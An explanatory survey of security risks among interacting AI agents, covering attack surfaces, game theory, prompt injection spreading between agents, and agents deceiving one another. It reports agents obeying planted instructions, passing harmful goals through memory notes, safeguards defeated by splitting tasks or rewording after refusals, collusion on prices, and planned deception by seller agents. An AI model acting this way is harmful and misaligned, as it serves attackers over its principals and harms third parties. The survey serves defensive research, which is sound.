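# Security risks when AI agents coordinate with each other: attack surfaces and game theory

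## What changes when AI agents deal with each other?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. A principal might ask an agent to book a flight, keep a warehouse stocked or fix a company's software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use both terms in roughly this way and admit that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear.

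Many agents still work alone, but a growing number interact with agents that belong to someone else. Personal assistants work with other people's assistants to schedule meetings, and trading agents negotiate on market platforms. Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to the case study collection *Agents of Chaos*.

Two or more agents that affect each other form a multi-agent system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that each agent makes its own decisions and may hold private information. It also notes that older networks of programs exchange data in fixed formats, while agents built on language models mostly write to each other in free text. A program that accepts only a date and a price can reject everything else, but an agent that reads prose has to work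 out what each sentence means, including whether it is an instruction.

Agents can affect each other by direct message or through a shared environment, which is anything that several of them can read or change, such as a server, a code repository or a market. If one agent edits a file that another later reads, the two have interacted without exchanging a message, and an operator who watches only messages will miss it. Agents can also turn a shared environment into a communication channel. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, about 700 by Greenblatt's (2026) count, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They coordinated it on what METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls an unsanctioned "message board".

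### Where an attacker can get in

A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. An AI agent gains more of these points when it deals with other agents.

| Part of the attack surface | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Messages | A supplier's agent tells a shop's purchasing agent, falsely, that the manager has approved a larger order. |
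| Tools and data | A travel-booking agent reads a hotel page on which a stranger has planted text that looks like an instruction. |
| Memory | An assistant saves a false account number for a regular supplier and pays into it months later. |
| Identity | An unknown agent introduces itself as the delivery firm's agent and asks for the door code. |
| Shared resources | One agent floods a booking server with requests, and other people's agents miss their slots. |
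| Incentives | A marketplace ranks sellers by reviews, so one seller runs twenty agents that praise its goods. |

The hotel page is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. If this works, the agent is compromised, meaning that it serves the attacker's purpose instead of its principal's.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks from OWASP, a community project on software security. The list has entries for messages, tools, memory and identity. The announcement cites one public incident for tool misuse and another for memory poisoning, but none for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures, so in December 2025 there was less public evidence for the risks that need several agents.

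An attacker can exploit shared resources and incentives without breaking into anything, unlike the other entries in the table. The server accepts the requests from the agent that floods it, and each of the twenty reviews may look like any other review.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system when connected. If so, testing and approving each agent separately does not ensure that the whole system is safe.

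Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither can leak a customer's address on its own, but together they can if the first agent is able to pass data to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that checks on individual agents cannot guarantee a safe group. The smallest counterexample needs three capabilities, here reading records, sending email and the forbidden leak, and the leak requires the first two together. If every capability needed just one other capability to unlock it, any route to the leak would start from something that one of the agents already had, and a test of that agent alone would have found it. The paper describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal, and the proof does not show how often real groups go wrong.

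The difficulty predates AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites earlier work by McCullough, who showed that two computer systems can each pass as secure but form an insecure system once connected. The paper reaches the same conclusion for agents that are provably safe on their own. It also shows that proving even a single agent safe can be hard. A checker that can only observe an agent's behaviour must, in the worst case, try every possible state of the agent's working memory, which is more than 10^30 states for a memory of a hundred yes-or-no entries. Some simple agents will be easy to check, but this result means that agents described as safe have often only passed some tests.

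Experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice, at least when a person deliberately exploits it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a study by Jones and others that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The strong model did the difficult but innocent-looking subtasks, and the weak one did the openly harmful ones. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Franco and Gershenson report a similar result from Kothamasu and others, in which models refused about 88 to 96% of harmful tasks when given them whole, but only about 6 to 17% when the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate session. In both studies a human designed the division of labour, so the results don't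 show how often agents would arrive at one by themselves.

The problem is worse when agents have different owners. A company that runs all its own agents can log every message in one place and have one overseer read the log. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out that agents from separate organisations have no common authority to verify their identities, and that privacy law may forbid the owners from pooling their logs. An agent that behaves well within its own organisation may then reveal secrets to another organisation's agent that asks in the right way. This is a position paper, and its attack scenarios are plausible but more hypothetical than observed.

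Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose a separate field for all this. They define multi-agent security as the study of security challenges in multi-agent systems, and they include:

- threats that arise or grow through interaction, whether by message or through a shared environment
- ways to prevent, detect and govern those threats
- the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination
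- the design of safe protocols and environments for agents to meet in
- the points where agents deal with people and institutions.

The trade-offs belong in the definition because the simplest defence, isolating the agents from each other, also removes the reason for having several. The paper calls its approach "anticipatory". It describes threats made possible by the structure of these systems, including some not yet seen widely in practice, so its catalogue is a poor guide to how common each threat is.

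### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Attackers are only one cause of failure in multi-agent systems. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the US rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small, and the researchers built the clash into it. Still, each model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would have found no fault.

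The report uses **conflict** broadly, for any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals that they could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. In the report's low-stakes example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little convenience, and everyone else finds the restaurants full. Perfect obedience would not prevent this, because the assistant is already doing what its user wants.

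AI agents engage in **collusion** when they cooperate in a way that harms a third party or their own principals and that the rules of the setting do not allow. For example, two sellers' agents might keep prices high together, which serves their owners and harms the buyers. Human collusion usually involves secrecy and intent, but Hammond and colleagues warn that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple pricing program, and that existing law may not cover what such programs do.

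The same report lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- private information
- network effects, where a small change in who is connected to whom alters the whole group
- selection pressures that favour bad behaviour
- feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
- difficulty in making credible promises
- abilities or goals that appear only in the group
- security weaknesses specific to multi-agent systems.

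The authors say that the list may be incomplete and that its items overlap.

### The polling game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It helps explain why agents that work as intended can produce a result none of their owners wants.

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, poll the same server, meaning that they repeatedly check it for new orders. Faster polling finds orders sooner, but each request adds load that slows the server for both companies. The agents are the *players*. Each picks a strategy, slow or fast, and receives a *payoff*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for its owner. The table lists A's payoff first.

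| | B polls slowly | B polls fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A polls slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A polls fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B polls slowly, A gets 3 from slow polling and 4 from fast, so A polls fast. If B polls fast, A gets 1 from slow and 2 from fast, so A still polls fast. A therefore does not need to guess what B will do. If B polls slowly with probability p, A gets an average of 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from fast polling and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from slow, so fast is better by exactly 1 for any p. The payoffs are the same for B, so both poll fast and each gets 2.

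This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that slowed down by itself would fall from 2 to 1. Both owners would prefer that both agents poll slowly, since each would get 3 instead of 2, but that is not an equilibrium because either agent could then move from 3 to 4 by speeding up. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the outcome is a conflict, although nobody attacked anyone and each owner could inspect its own agent and find it doing its job. This pattern of payoffs is called the prisoner's dilemma.

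With other payoffs, agents can fail to coordinate because they expect different equilibria. When two drivers only need to choose the same side of the road, for example, "both left" and "both right" are each Nash equilibria, and the theory alone does not determine which one they will reach.

### Do language-model agents fit the model?

The polling game assumes that one number per outcome captures everything an owner cares about, and that both players know these numbers. It also assumes that each agent works out its best response without error, using no time or compute. The agents meet only once; if they met repeatedly, the fear of retaliation could keep them polling slowly. They also choose independently, so A's choice carries no information about B's.

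That independence is doubtful for AI agents, because many of them are copies of the same model. Suppose B will make the same choice as A with probability q. Slow polling then earns A an average of 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and fast polling earns 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q. Slow polling earns more when q exceeds three quarters. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound, since A's choice does not cause B's.

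Some models play as though they accepted it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on one-round games with no communication. Each copy was given the payoffs, told to maximise its own reward, and told that its counterpart ran the same model. The researchers scored each pair's joint payoff so that 0 meant the Nash equilibrium (the worst one, if there were several) and 1 meant the best possible joint result. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the smaller, openly available models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. With the polling payoffs, a score of 0.5 would mean a joint payoff of 5, halfway between the 4 that theory predicts and the 6 the pair would get if both chose slow.

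The similarity that helped there hurt results in games that reward *different* choices. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, probably because two copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. Results also fell in games between teams, mostly below the Nash level once each agent had three actions to choose from. The two strongest models were left out of those games because of cost. Unlike the copies in this experiment, agents with different owners will often not know which model they are facing.

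The wording of the task also affects whether agents cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a limited resource. The agents settled at the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise their gain in the current round only. In another version, two agents were told to maximise their total over ten rounds, with a hint that everyone saves money if all bids fall together. The prompt also included advice to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish a greedy one. These agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instructions can steer agents into cooperation than that agents cooperate unprompted.

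AI agents' play can depend on things that game theory leaves out. In theory, multiplying or dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change any player's best response. But in the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o played more selfishly as the payoffs shrank. Models that did comparatively well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if the language of a prompt or an added paragraph of advice can change how an agent plays, text from an outsider may be able to do so too. A payoff table based on the owner's wishes would then no longer describe what the agent is pursuing.

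## How can a harmful message spread from one agent to others?

A language model reads the owner's instructions, the user's request and any web page the agent opens as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker can type the misleading text to the agent directly or, as with the hotel page, leave it where the agent will find it. *Agents of Chaos* describes the weakness as structural rather than a bug that developers can simply fix.

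A harmful message that reaches an agent working alone can only do damage within that agent's reach. The message can travel further once the agent deals with other agents. Another agent may trust a message from the first agent more than it would trust a web page, may use its own permissions to act on the first agent's behalf, and may pass the message on or save it where others will read it.

### Trust and borrowed permissions

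*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether models are less careful with requests from other agents. The study gave 18 models, all current in July 2025, a request to run a harmful program, and varied only how the request arrived. Seventeen models ran the program when the request was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document the agent looked up, and all 18 when another agent asked. Some models therefore obeyed a request from an agent that they refused from another source. However, this comparison rests on very few models, because only one resisted the prompt and three resisted the document.

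Hostile agents may also succeed because they are persuasive. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), a hostile agent inside a group did more damage in almost all settings than fixed text inserted through the user's input. It did only slightly more damage than text inserted through a tool's output. The paper attributes the hostile agent's advantage to its skill at manipulation. Unlike fixed text, an agent can try a new argument after a refusal.

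An agent that trusts a peer may also use its own permissions on the peer's behalf. For example, a scheduling agent that has no right to spend money could ask a purchasing agent to pay a bill. The purchasing agent does have that right, so the payment looks valid to the bank. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Many access controls miss it because they check who performs an action and not who asked for it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists confused deputy attacks among the risks that appear once agents can use tools.

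People can exploit a deputy too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told someone else's agent that time was running out and asked it for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, and most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher.

### One message, four agents

Suppose a firm uses three agents to organise meetings. One searches the web for venues, one plans the meetings and keeps shared notes, and one pays with the company card. A prankster has added a paragraph to a venue's review page, asking any agent that reads it to provide yellow balloons at every meeting and to pass the request on to the agents it works with.

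1. The search agent reads the page while comparing rooms. It mistakes the paragraph for a requirement and puts the balloons in its summary.
2. The planning agent receives the summary from a colleague. The summary doesn't mention a stranger's review, so the planner saves the balloons in the shared notes as a standing rule.
3. The next morning, the purchasing agent reads the notes and buys forty balloons. It has never opened the review page, but it is now a confused deputy, spending the firm's money for a prankster.
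4. The planner sends the arrangements to a client's agent and includes the rule. The client's agent saves it as well, and the request has reached a second company.

The first step hid where the request came from, because text from a stranger's review now appeared in another agent's summary. By the third step, deleting the review or restarting the search agent would change nothing, because the rule is in the notes. But the request spreads only if agents accept it and pass it on. The search agent could have ignored the paragraph, or the planner could have left it out of its message to the client.

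### The contagion model

Researchers borrow a simple model from the study of disease, and call an agent infected once it has accepted the message. The average number of new infections that each compromised agent causes is

**R = contacts × chance of acceptance × chance of passing on**

Suppose a compromised agent has 10 contacts, passes the message to each with probability 0.5, and each recipient accepts it with probability 0.3. Then R = 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The first agent infects 1.5 others on average, those infect 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58 new infections. If a defender halves the chance of acceptance, R falls to 0.75 and each generation is smaller than the last. The outbreak then reaches four agents on average, including the first, since 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4.

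A harmful message tends to keep spreading when R is above 1 and die out when R is below 1. Halving the number of contacts has the same effect on R as halving the chance of passing the message on, so a defender can start with whichever is easiest to change. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% in a test with six agents.

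R is an average, and luck matters while few agents are infected. If a compromised agent has a separate 15% chance of infecting each of its ten contacts, an outbreak with R = 1.5 still dies out on its own about 37% of the time. If instead half of all compromised agents never pass the message on and the other half send it to everyone, R is still 1.5, but the outbreak dies out about 69% of the time.

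Agents can also recover, for example when the message drops out of their memory. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, add this to the model. In each round, all agents form random pairs in which one asks and the other answers. An infected asker infects a clean answerer with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ. If x is the infected share of the population, its change per round is approximately

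βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

The first term represents new infections. It is divided by 2 because an infected agent is the asker only half the time, and multiplied by 1 − x because only clean partners can be infected. When x is small, 1 − x is close to 1, so the infection grows only if β/2 is larger than γ. In that case it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out. For example, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, two thirds of the agents end up infected, but if γ rises to 0.3, the infection dies out.

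Both versions treat all agents as alike and their contacts as random. But agents that share a model may nearly all accept a message or nearly all refuse it, and agents on a small team repeatedly contact the same few others, which may already be infected. The model also measures infections, not harm, although one infected agent with a company card can do more harm than fifty without one.

It also assumes that every infection comes from another agent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that many agents can also pick up the same bad influence from a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website. Many agents can then fail at once, even if R is zero.

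Finally, an agent may be more likely to accept a harmful message as more of the others accept it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents and found that agents leaned towards whatever they perceived as the majority view. A few hostile members could tip a group into a harmful position that lasted after the manipulation stopped. Harmful behaviour can also spread without a planted message. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models became more anti-social over repeated three-player games, and reminding them of their original instructions often made this worse.

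### The first simulations

Two studies from 2024 showed that this kind of spread was possible, using models that are now old. Gu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads both images and text. They altered a picture so that agents that retrieved it from memory produced harmful output and passed the picture to their next partner. It infected almost all of one million simulated agents within 27 to 31 rounds. That run began with the picture in 1,024 agents' memories to save computation, but in runs with 256 agents one copy was enough.

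Recovery limited the spread in practice as well as in theory. In one set of runs, the researchers cut each agent's picture memory from ten images to two, so new pictures pushed out old ones sooner. The share of agents producing the harmful output in round 16 fell from 78% to 54%. The researchers also tried to start an outbreak with written text, but it infected no agents.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got text to spread between agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They built chains in which the first agent read an outside document and the others summarised, edited and rewrote its output. They compared planted text that included an instruction to copy it onwards with planted text that did not. When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation, text without the instruction rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying text could go further, although it succeeded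 about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history.

Planted text that told agents to copy it onward did not always work better than simpler text without that instruction. Stealing data required several agents to cooperate, with one fetching the records and another sending them out. In longer chains with a full shared history, the simpler text worked better for this, probably because copying was an extra step that each agent could get wrong. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not clearly safer than GPT-3.5. It ignored the planted text more often, but carried it out more accurately when it was compromised.

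Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs. The message started with one compromised agent and reached all 10 residents of the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 residents of the next smallest by turn 6.3. The spread depended on the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent recalled three memories, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. When the message did not manipulate that rating, agents stopped recalling it and the number of infections soon fell to zero.

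### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

Newer work uses stronger models and more realistic tools. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies goals and beliefs that spread because one agent persuades another to adopt them. The researchers, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, had a language model rewrite the messages over several generations and kept the versions that spread best, so their results describe messages selected for their ability to spread rather than typical harmful ones.

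In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started out infected with an idea and could only send messages. After 30 turns, a separate model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea. A message about AI systems dominating humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A love of whales spread more widely. In one run, the agents neglected their coding tasks to design a project for translating whale sounds.

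Few infected agents did anything dangerous. With the AI dominance message, agents often wrote files meant to preserve the idea, but an agent probed the cloud system that hosted it in only one of 20 trials. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, the idea usually spread no further than that teammate.

The second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent met a clean one, they exchanged messages for ten turns each, and the system then wiped both conversations, leaving only saved files. If the second agent was infected, it met a new one, and the chain continued for up to ten meetings. If each meeting infects a new agent with probability p, the message spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others. This is the same condition as R > 1, where p covers both accepting the message and passing it on.

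Broad ideologies often changed as they passed between agents. A message about American dominance turned into one about concern for the computer system the agents ran on. It kept spreading but no longer served its original purpose. Messages that asked for a specific action, such as creating a text file containing a cryptocurrency advert or deleting a user's files, stayed intact more often. For these, the researchers recorded whether each failure came from the sender or the receiver, so both probabilities in the contagion model can be calculated.

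| Where the infected agent had saved the message | Passed it on | Accepted, if passed on | Infections per meeting (p) | Meetings needed to spread (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the file of standing instructions that it loads at every start | 77% | about 71% | 55% | more than 1.8 |
| In another file | 32% | about 53% | 17% | more than 5.9 |

Most of the difference came from how often agents passed the message on. Agents that had to find the message in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it. Agents with tasks to do also spread it less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot about it. Agents also became more suspicious when the researchers presented the conversation as taking place on a social network.

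Susceptibility also varied by model, but stronger models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action messages even when its own instructions contained them, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI dominance message in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agents' standing instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas. It stopped nearly all infections, even after the researchers bred new messages to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but limited for now. Anderson interprets their results as evidence that it is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that they might instead show how hard it is to simulate the kinds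 of ideas that would spread in real groups of agents.

The artificial setting made spreading easier, because most agents had little to do except talk to the stranger they had just met, and they could rewrite their own standing instructions. But the researchers used a simple breeding method and gave the agents little time, so a determined attacker might do better. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such messages to become more useful to attackers as companies deploy specialised agents, since the only way to reach an agent with valuable permissions may be through several others. Removing an established infection could be difficult, because any infected agent that the owner misses can infect the rest again.

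Memory looks riskier in a later study, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which examined agents that already had harmful goals and wrote notes for the agents that came after them. Every leading model tested could pass on its goals through these notes. This happened in 18% of runs even when the first agent had only harmful values, with no specific goal and no instruction to spread them. Goals survived 100 unrelated work sessions and carried over to more capable successors.

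Having a Claude Opus model audit the notes in memory reduced the spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory altogether still left it at 11%, because the goals could also travel through ordinary files. An agent has good reason to rely on notes from its predecessor, so a warning about persuasive strangers may do less to protect it.

### Tests with live tools

*Agents of Chaos* tested agents with working email accounts, chat, persistent memory and the ability to run commands, rather than simulated groups. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six of these agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated virtual machine.

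In a case similar to the balloon example, a researcher persuaded someone else's agent to help write rules for a chat server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, and the researcher later edited them to add harmful instructions. When the researcher told the agent to follow the rules, it refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and the agent eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the server and sent another agent emails designed to make that agent shut down.

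The agent also shared the link with a second agent, although the researcher had not asked it to and the rules did not call for it. This exposed the second agent to the same instructions, but the study does not describe it acting on them. The case therefore shows most of the steps by which a harmful message could spread between agents using real tools, but it does not show one compromised agent compromising another.

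In another attempt, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a message that would have made its readers leak information and spread a false alarm. The agent refused, whether the instructions came as encoded text, inside an image or as fake system settings. However, the requester's apparent identity made a difference in a separate test, where a researcher posed as an agent's owner and reported an invented emergency. The agent sent a false accusation to its entire mailing list.

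Agents can spread caution in the same way. After a researcher asked two agents to move files, one warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and the second promised to refuse them in future. In the contagion model, such a warning lowers the chance that an agent accepts a harmful message. But the researchers found no record of the new policy in the second agent's memory, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

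The study looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. Its agents also ran without recommended protections. They were built on OpenClaw, software whose makers advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly.

There is less evidence that harmful messages spread between agents on public networks. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, the social platform for agents, and could not produce a message that spread through its posts alone. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less. Only a version that relied partly on ordinary malware had moderate success, and only with Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

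## How can one agent profit from deceiving another?

Prompt injection works because an agent mistakes text for an instruction, but an agent can also exploit another with an ordinary false statement. If a hotel's agent falsely claims that only one room is left, a traveler's agent can follow its own instructions perfectly and still overpay. A filter that searches messages for planted instructions would miss this lie. The hotel could also lie about who is speaking, for instance by running ten agents that pose as rival guests.

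### Cheap talk

In economics, a message is *cheap talk* if the listener cannot verify it and lying does not directly reduce the sender's payoff (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). A landlord's claim that a flat is quiet is cheap talk, while a certified noise measurement is not, because the landlord can withhold it but cannot fake it. Much of the free text that agents send each other is closer to cheap talk than to certified evidence.

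How much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on what the sender wants. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the two extremes. If both sides want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener does just as well by ignoring the sender's messages, which economists then call babbling. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between.

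Suppose a repair firm's agent has inspected a boiler and knows how many hours the job needs. The customer's agent must decide how many hours to approve, but knows only that any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. It wants to approve exactly what the job needs. The firm wants one hour more than that, and no more, because its crew has other bookings. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the approved hours and the number it wants.

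The customer's agent cannot rely on exact figures from the firm's agent. If it believed them, the firm's agent would report five hours for a four-hour job. If the customer's agent then began subtracting an hour, the firm's agent would report six.

A vaguer report can be honest. Suppose "short" means less than three hours and "long" means more. The customer's agent approves the average of each range, which is 1.5 hours for a short job and 6.5 for a long one. For a two-hour job, the firm wants three hours approved. Reporting "short" gets it 1.5 hours less than it wants, while "long" gets it 3.5 hours more, so its agent tells the truth.

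The boundary has to be at three hours because a firm with a three-hour job wants four, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5. If the firm wants b extra hours, the boundary is at 5 − 2b by the same calculation. A greedier firm will therefore honestly call a smaller range of jobs short, and once b reaches 2.5 the range is empty and its reports are worthless. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender's equilibrium messages always reveal only a range. The messages tend to be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

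Nobody is fooled in this equilibrium, because the customer's agent knows what the firm wants and interprets "long" accordingly. Both sides still lose something, since the approved hours rarely match the job. A biased sender profits from deception when the listener fails to discount its claims. If the customer's agent approved whatever figure it received, the firm would get its extra hour every time.

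### The lying scout

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether Claude models discount an unreliable source without being told to. In each episode, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported on part of that world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

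The researchers compared the models with two simple strategies. One trusted every scout and averaged all the reports. The other ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second strategy. Random guessing between two routes would be right 50% of the time. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line of models, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

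An agent can profit by telling the truth until a lie is worth most, which probably makes it harder to catch than a scout that lies at a fixed rate. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that model-run sellers plan this kind of deception without being told to cheat. It probed the sellers' intentions in a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation. Every seller planned to cheat at the end of the game, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt it. Less often, sellers planned to exploit differences in value between sales (23% of the time) or the delay before cheating affects a seller's reputation (16%). These figures count intentions, so they do not show how much money such sellers would take.

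### When the facts are divided

Anthropic's researchers also tested the opposite problem, in which nobody lies but the agents need to believe each other. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses for a client. They all know the same three points in favour of Oak House, and each also knows one point in favour of Elm House that the others don't. Each agent alone prefers Oak House, but together they know four points in favour of Elm House, which makes it the better choice if all the points count equally.

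In the experiment, groups of four agents discussed similar choices about hiring, investment and property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but 17 to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups struggled to share and use the facts, not to understand them.

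The weaker groups did little or no better than random voting. If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, the better option would get at least three votes in 5 of the 16 outcomes, or 31% of the time. With 400 episodes, sampling error is less than five percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest.

### Why more suspicion is not the answer

Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout, but groups with divided facts would perform worse. In both experiments, an agent hears a claim from one source that conflicts with what the others seem to believe. If such a claim is true with probability t, acting on it is right with probability t and ignoring it is right with probability 1 − t. When two honest scouts contradict the liar, t is low, so the listener should ignore the liar's claim. In the house example, every private fact is true,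 but an agent that dismisses them all will choose Oak House every time.

No fixed level of suspicion suits both cases, so an agent has to adjust its trust to the source. It can do this by considering what the sender wants, as the theory of cheap talk suggests. The four agents choosing a house work for the same client and have no reason to mislead each other, but the seller's agent has a reason to mislead them. Anthropic compares this with human courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the result but protect a lone witness.

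According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but the models don't tend to act on this unprompted. A warning in an agent's instructions might help, but it would have to be specific, because a general warning to distrust other agents could make an agent dismiss another agent that has the crucial fact.

### Buying from a stranger's agent

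Sellers can profit at buyers' expense by agreeing on prices, as agents did in Anthropic's pricing experiment, but a single seller can also try to mislead buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market to test this. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained from a purchase only if it included everything they had asked for, and gained more if the price was low.

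The researchers let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, made-up reviews and scares about competitors' safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the deceptive businesses. Invented credentials and popularity were enough to sway the two small models. The study also tested prompt injection, which in some cases redirected all of the weaker models' payments.

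Even the models that resisted false claims tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller could exploit them without lying by answering quickly. Customers' agents chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by false claims, took the first offer every time in some settings.

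Taking the first offer hurts customers when a worse business answers first, and there are signs that this happened. When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents 100 search results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning, so not at its best) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which then made the first offer. But most models did not contact many more businesses when they had more results, so this may be only part of the explanation.

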